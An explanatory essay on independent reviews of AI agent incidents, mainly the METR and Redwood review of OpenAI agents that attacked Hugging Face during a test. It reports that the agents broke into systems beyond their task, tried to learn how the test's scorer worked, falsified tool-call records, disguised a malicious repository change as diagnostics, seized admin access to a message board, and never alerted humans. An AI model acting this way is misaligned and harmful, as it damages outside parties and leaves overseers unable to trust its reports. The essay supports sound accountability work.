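OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report came out on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

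OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This limit excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour.

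The agreement did not cover how far the agents had got into other people's systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether the agents had attacked anyone else for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. A company that suspected it was another victim would therefore learn little from the review.

The reviewers found a good way to test whether OpenAI had given them enough material. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers also had the agents' messages, which came from a different system. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of the fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly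 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time, the reviewers identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. With one miss in 100, up to about 5 per cent of the messages could have come from agents outside the set. The test also can't detect an agent that attacked somebody without posting a message.

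The extra transcripts affected what the reviewers found. They discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified records of tool calls, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. The reviewers had asked for broader data on 3 August but offered to continue without it if they could explain the gap. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting the data would take time. If the review had ended after the planned two days, it would probably have missed the falsifications.

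### What the reviewers found and could not check

The review found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other ExploitGym runs and learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up this check. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours of setting up their message board, although many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal them.

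About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of OpenAI's internal research model. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

The reviewers couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems running it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

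Another weakness was that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Its summaries often described events from the agent's viewpoint. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as routine diagnostics. The reviewers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. Having another developer's model reread a sample would be a sensible check, if OpenAI could arrange it without exposing the transcripts.

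OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Reviewers who depend on invitations from companies have a reason to soften their criticism. These reviewers acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

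OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. The reviewers had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. Forlini noted that it did not include the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, any code, or any of the real messages OpenAI had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's slightly shorter report included code and evidence from its own systems.

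Wijk and colleagues fill some of these gaps. They quote many of the agents' messages and explain that the prompt included an instruction to use one particular software flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. The prompt's exact wording would still be useful, because unclear or mistaken instructions about scope contributed to the incidents at Anthropic and AISI.

### Reviews of Anthropic and AISI

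On 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its capture-the-flag incidents. The agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with it. These terms are better than OpenAI's in one important respect, because they let METR look for similar behaviour at other times.

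If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. There is no public sign of any findings yet. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications that runs to 5 November, includes no report on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's. The list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it may be missing others. METR may also have extended the work.

METR has published other reviews of Anthropic that readers could mistake for this one. One is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

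AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident and that the two were still working out the scope. They don't appear to have announced any terms since.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" to the company. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR will publish its own assessments, including those of incidents, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

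Those categories could still cover a lot, particularly if lawyers ran the company's own investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company may want to withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was still able to tell readers about the redactions. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is a more commercially sensitive subject than a break-in.

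### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with a comparable conflict would have to withdraw from an audit.

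The lack of authority seems the most serious problem. METR can tell the public that a company refused to hand something over, but it can't force the company to do so. Personal ties are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills, though METR could at least keep researchers with close ties to a company off that company's review. In the OpenAI case, the reviewers showed that the first set of transcripts they received was badly incomplete, and they published that finding.

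METR also runs agents in its own evaluations, so it needs checking too. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. Ideally, another organisation would repeat that scan.

### Other ways to check an account

A victim's own reconstruction, like Hugging Face's, can be the best check because it draws on records the operator never controlled, but most victims lack the staff to produce one. An operator can help by asking victims to compare the transcript extracts in the notice with their own logs and report any mismatch.

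Operators also hire security firms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. Such firms have long experience with servers and network logs, which were not the focus of METR's review. But the operator is their client, and it isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI hired them through its lawyers, an arrangement that could help keep their findings confidential. An operator could address this by publishing a short statement, signed by the firm, that lists what the firm checked, what it confirmed and what it couldn't see.

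Published transcripts let anyone check the operator's quotations and interpretation. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI incident, which it considered the most worrying of its four incidents. That was a good choice, because an operator trying to look better would have released a milder one. Still, it covers only one of the seven runs involved, and readers can't tell from a transcript whether the operator missed other incidents.

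Regular public reports can reveal patterns that a single report can't. OpenAI published six incident reports in September 2026, and Anthropic has promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it will report and when. An operator that publishes its criteria in advance has less excuse for leaving out an embarrassing case. Outsiders can also count how many incidents first become public through other sources. Journalists revealed the hijacking of a German website and Google's test intrusions before the companies did, which suggests that voluntary reports alone would be incomplete.

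### Reasons to limit access

Operators have some good reasons not to publish everything. Transcripts can contain victims' private data, working passwords and unfixed flaws. Anthropic adds that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power.

Sharing transcripts with reviewers also carries a risk because attackers may target the reviewers. METR reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May they probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

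These are better reasons to limit publication than to stop a reviewer from reading the evidence. OpenAI protected the data by letting the METR and Redwood researchers read unredacted transcripts on its premises. Some restrictions should also be temporary. An operator can publish the details of a flaw once the affected organisations have fixed it. It can also ask victims whether they want a reviewer to see their records. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, so it helps if reviewers can describe what the operator removed.

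### What investigation boards can do

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates without needing the airline's permission. It is independent of the aviation regulator, takes control of the wreckage and flight recorders, and can compel people to provide evidence. The airline and the manufacturer usually help because they know the aircraft, but they work under the board's direction and can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them in the investigation.

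The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and US law generally keeps its conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to be frank. To protect privacy, the law also forbids the board to release audio from cockpit recordings, though the board can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was weaker because it could not compel companies to provide evidence. The US government set it up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. In its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board found that Microsoft had admitted to the board that a public explanation was wrong, but corrected it only about four months later, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were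 investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

The reviews compare as follows:

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, October terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The board | The government | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can the company remove material from the report? | No | No veto | Yes, any non-public information | Yes, in set categories |

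A similar board for AI could order an operator to preserve its transcripts and network logs, choose which dates to examine, and contact affected parties itself. It would have been especially useful in the OpenAI case, where the agreed dates excluded both the earliest warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

But an agent's entry into a company's database, unlike a plane crash, can easily go unnoticed, so a board would need a law requiring operators to report incidents well below the current thresholds. It would also need experts who can analyse models, and most of them work for AI companies or know people who do. It could limit its workload by investigating only the most serious cases and spot-checking the rest.

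### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and its evaluators already include the research organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring in people who have been attacked by an agent.

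It isn't publicly clear whether the auditors' remit includes incidents. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, rather than reconstructing what an agent did. In a September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader commitment that embedded evaluators will report incidents.

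Even an ordinary audit could help affected parties if it covered incident response. The auditor could choose a sample of past incidents, compare the operator's notices with the transcripts, and check how long the operator took to notify each person. It could also draw its own sample of runs with unexplained outside connections to look for incidents the operator missed. The accord covers only six companies, though, so it wouldn't provide an auditor for AISI or for a small business whose agent broke into somebody's database.
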